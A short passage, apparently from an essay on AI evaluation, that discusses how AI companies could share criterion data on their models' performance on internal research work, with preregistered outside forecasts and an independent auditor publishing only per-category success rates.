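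The best criterion data are inside AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them secret and to present their models favourably. Outsiders can use their own research as a criterion, as Epoch AI did, but that research may differ from the work of training a leading model. A company could reveal more without publishing its tasks. Outside researchers would first register their forecasts, and the company would then run the models on its internal work. An independent auditor would check the grading and publish only the success rates for each category on Epoch AI's list.
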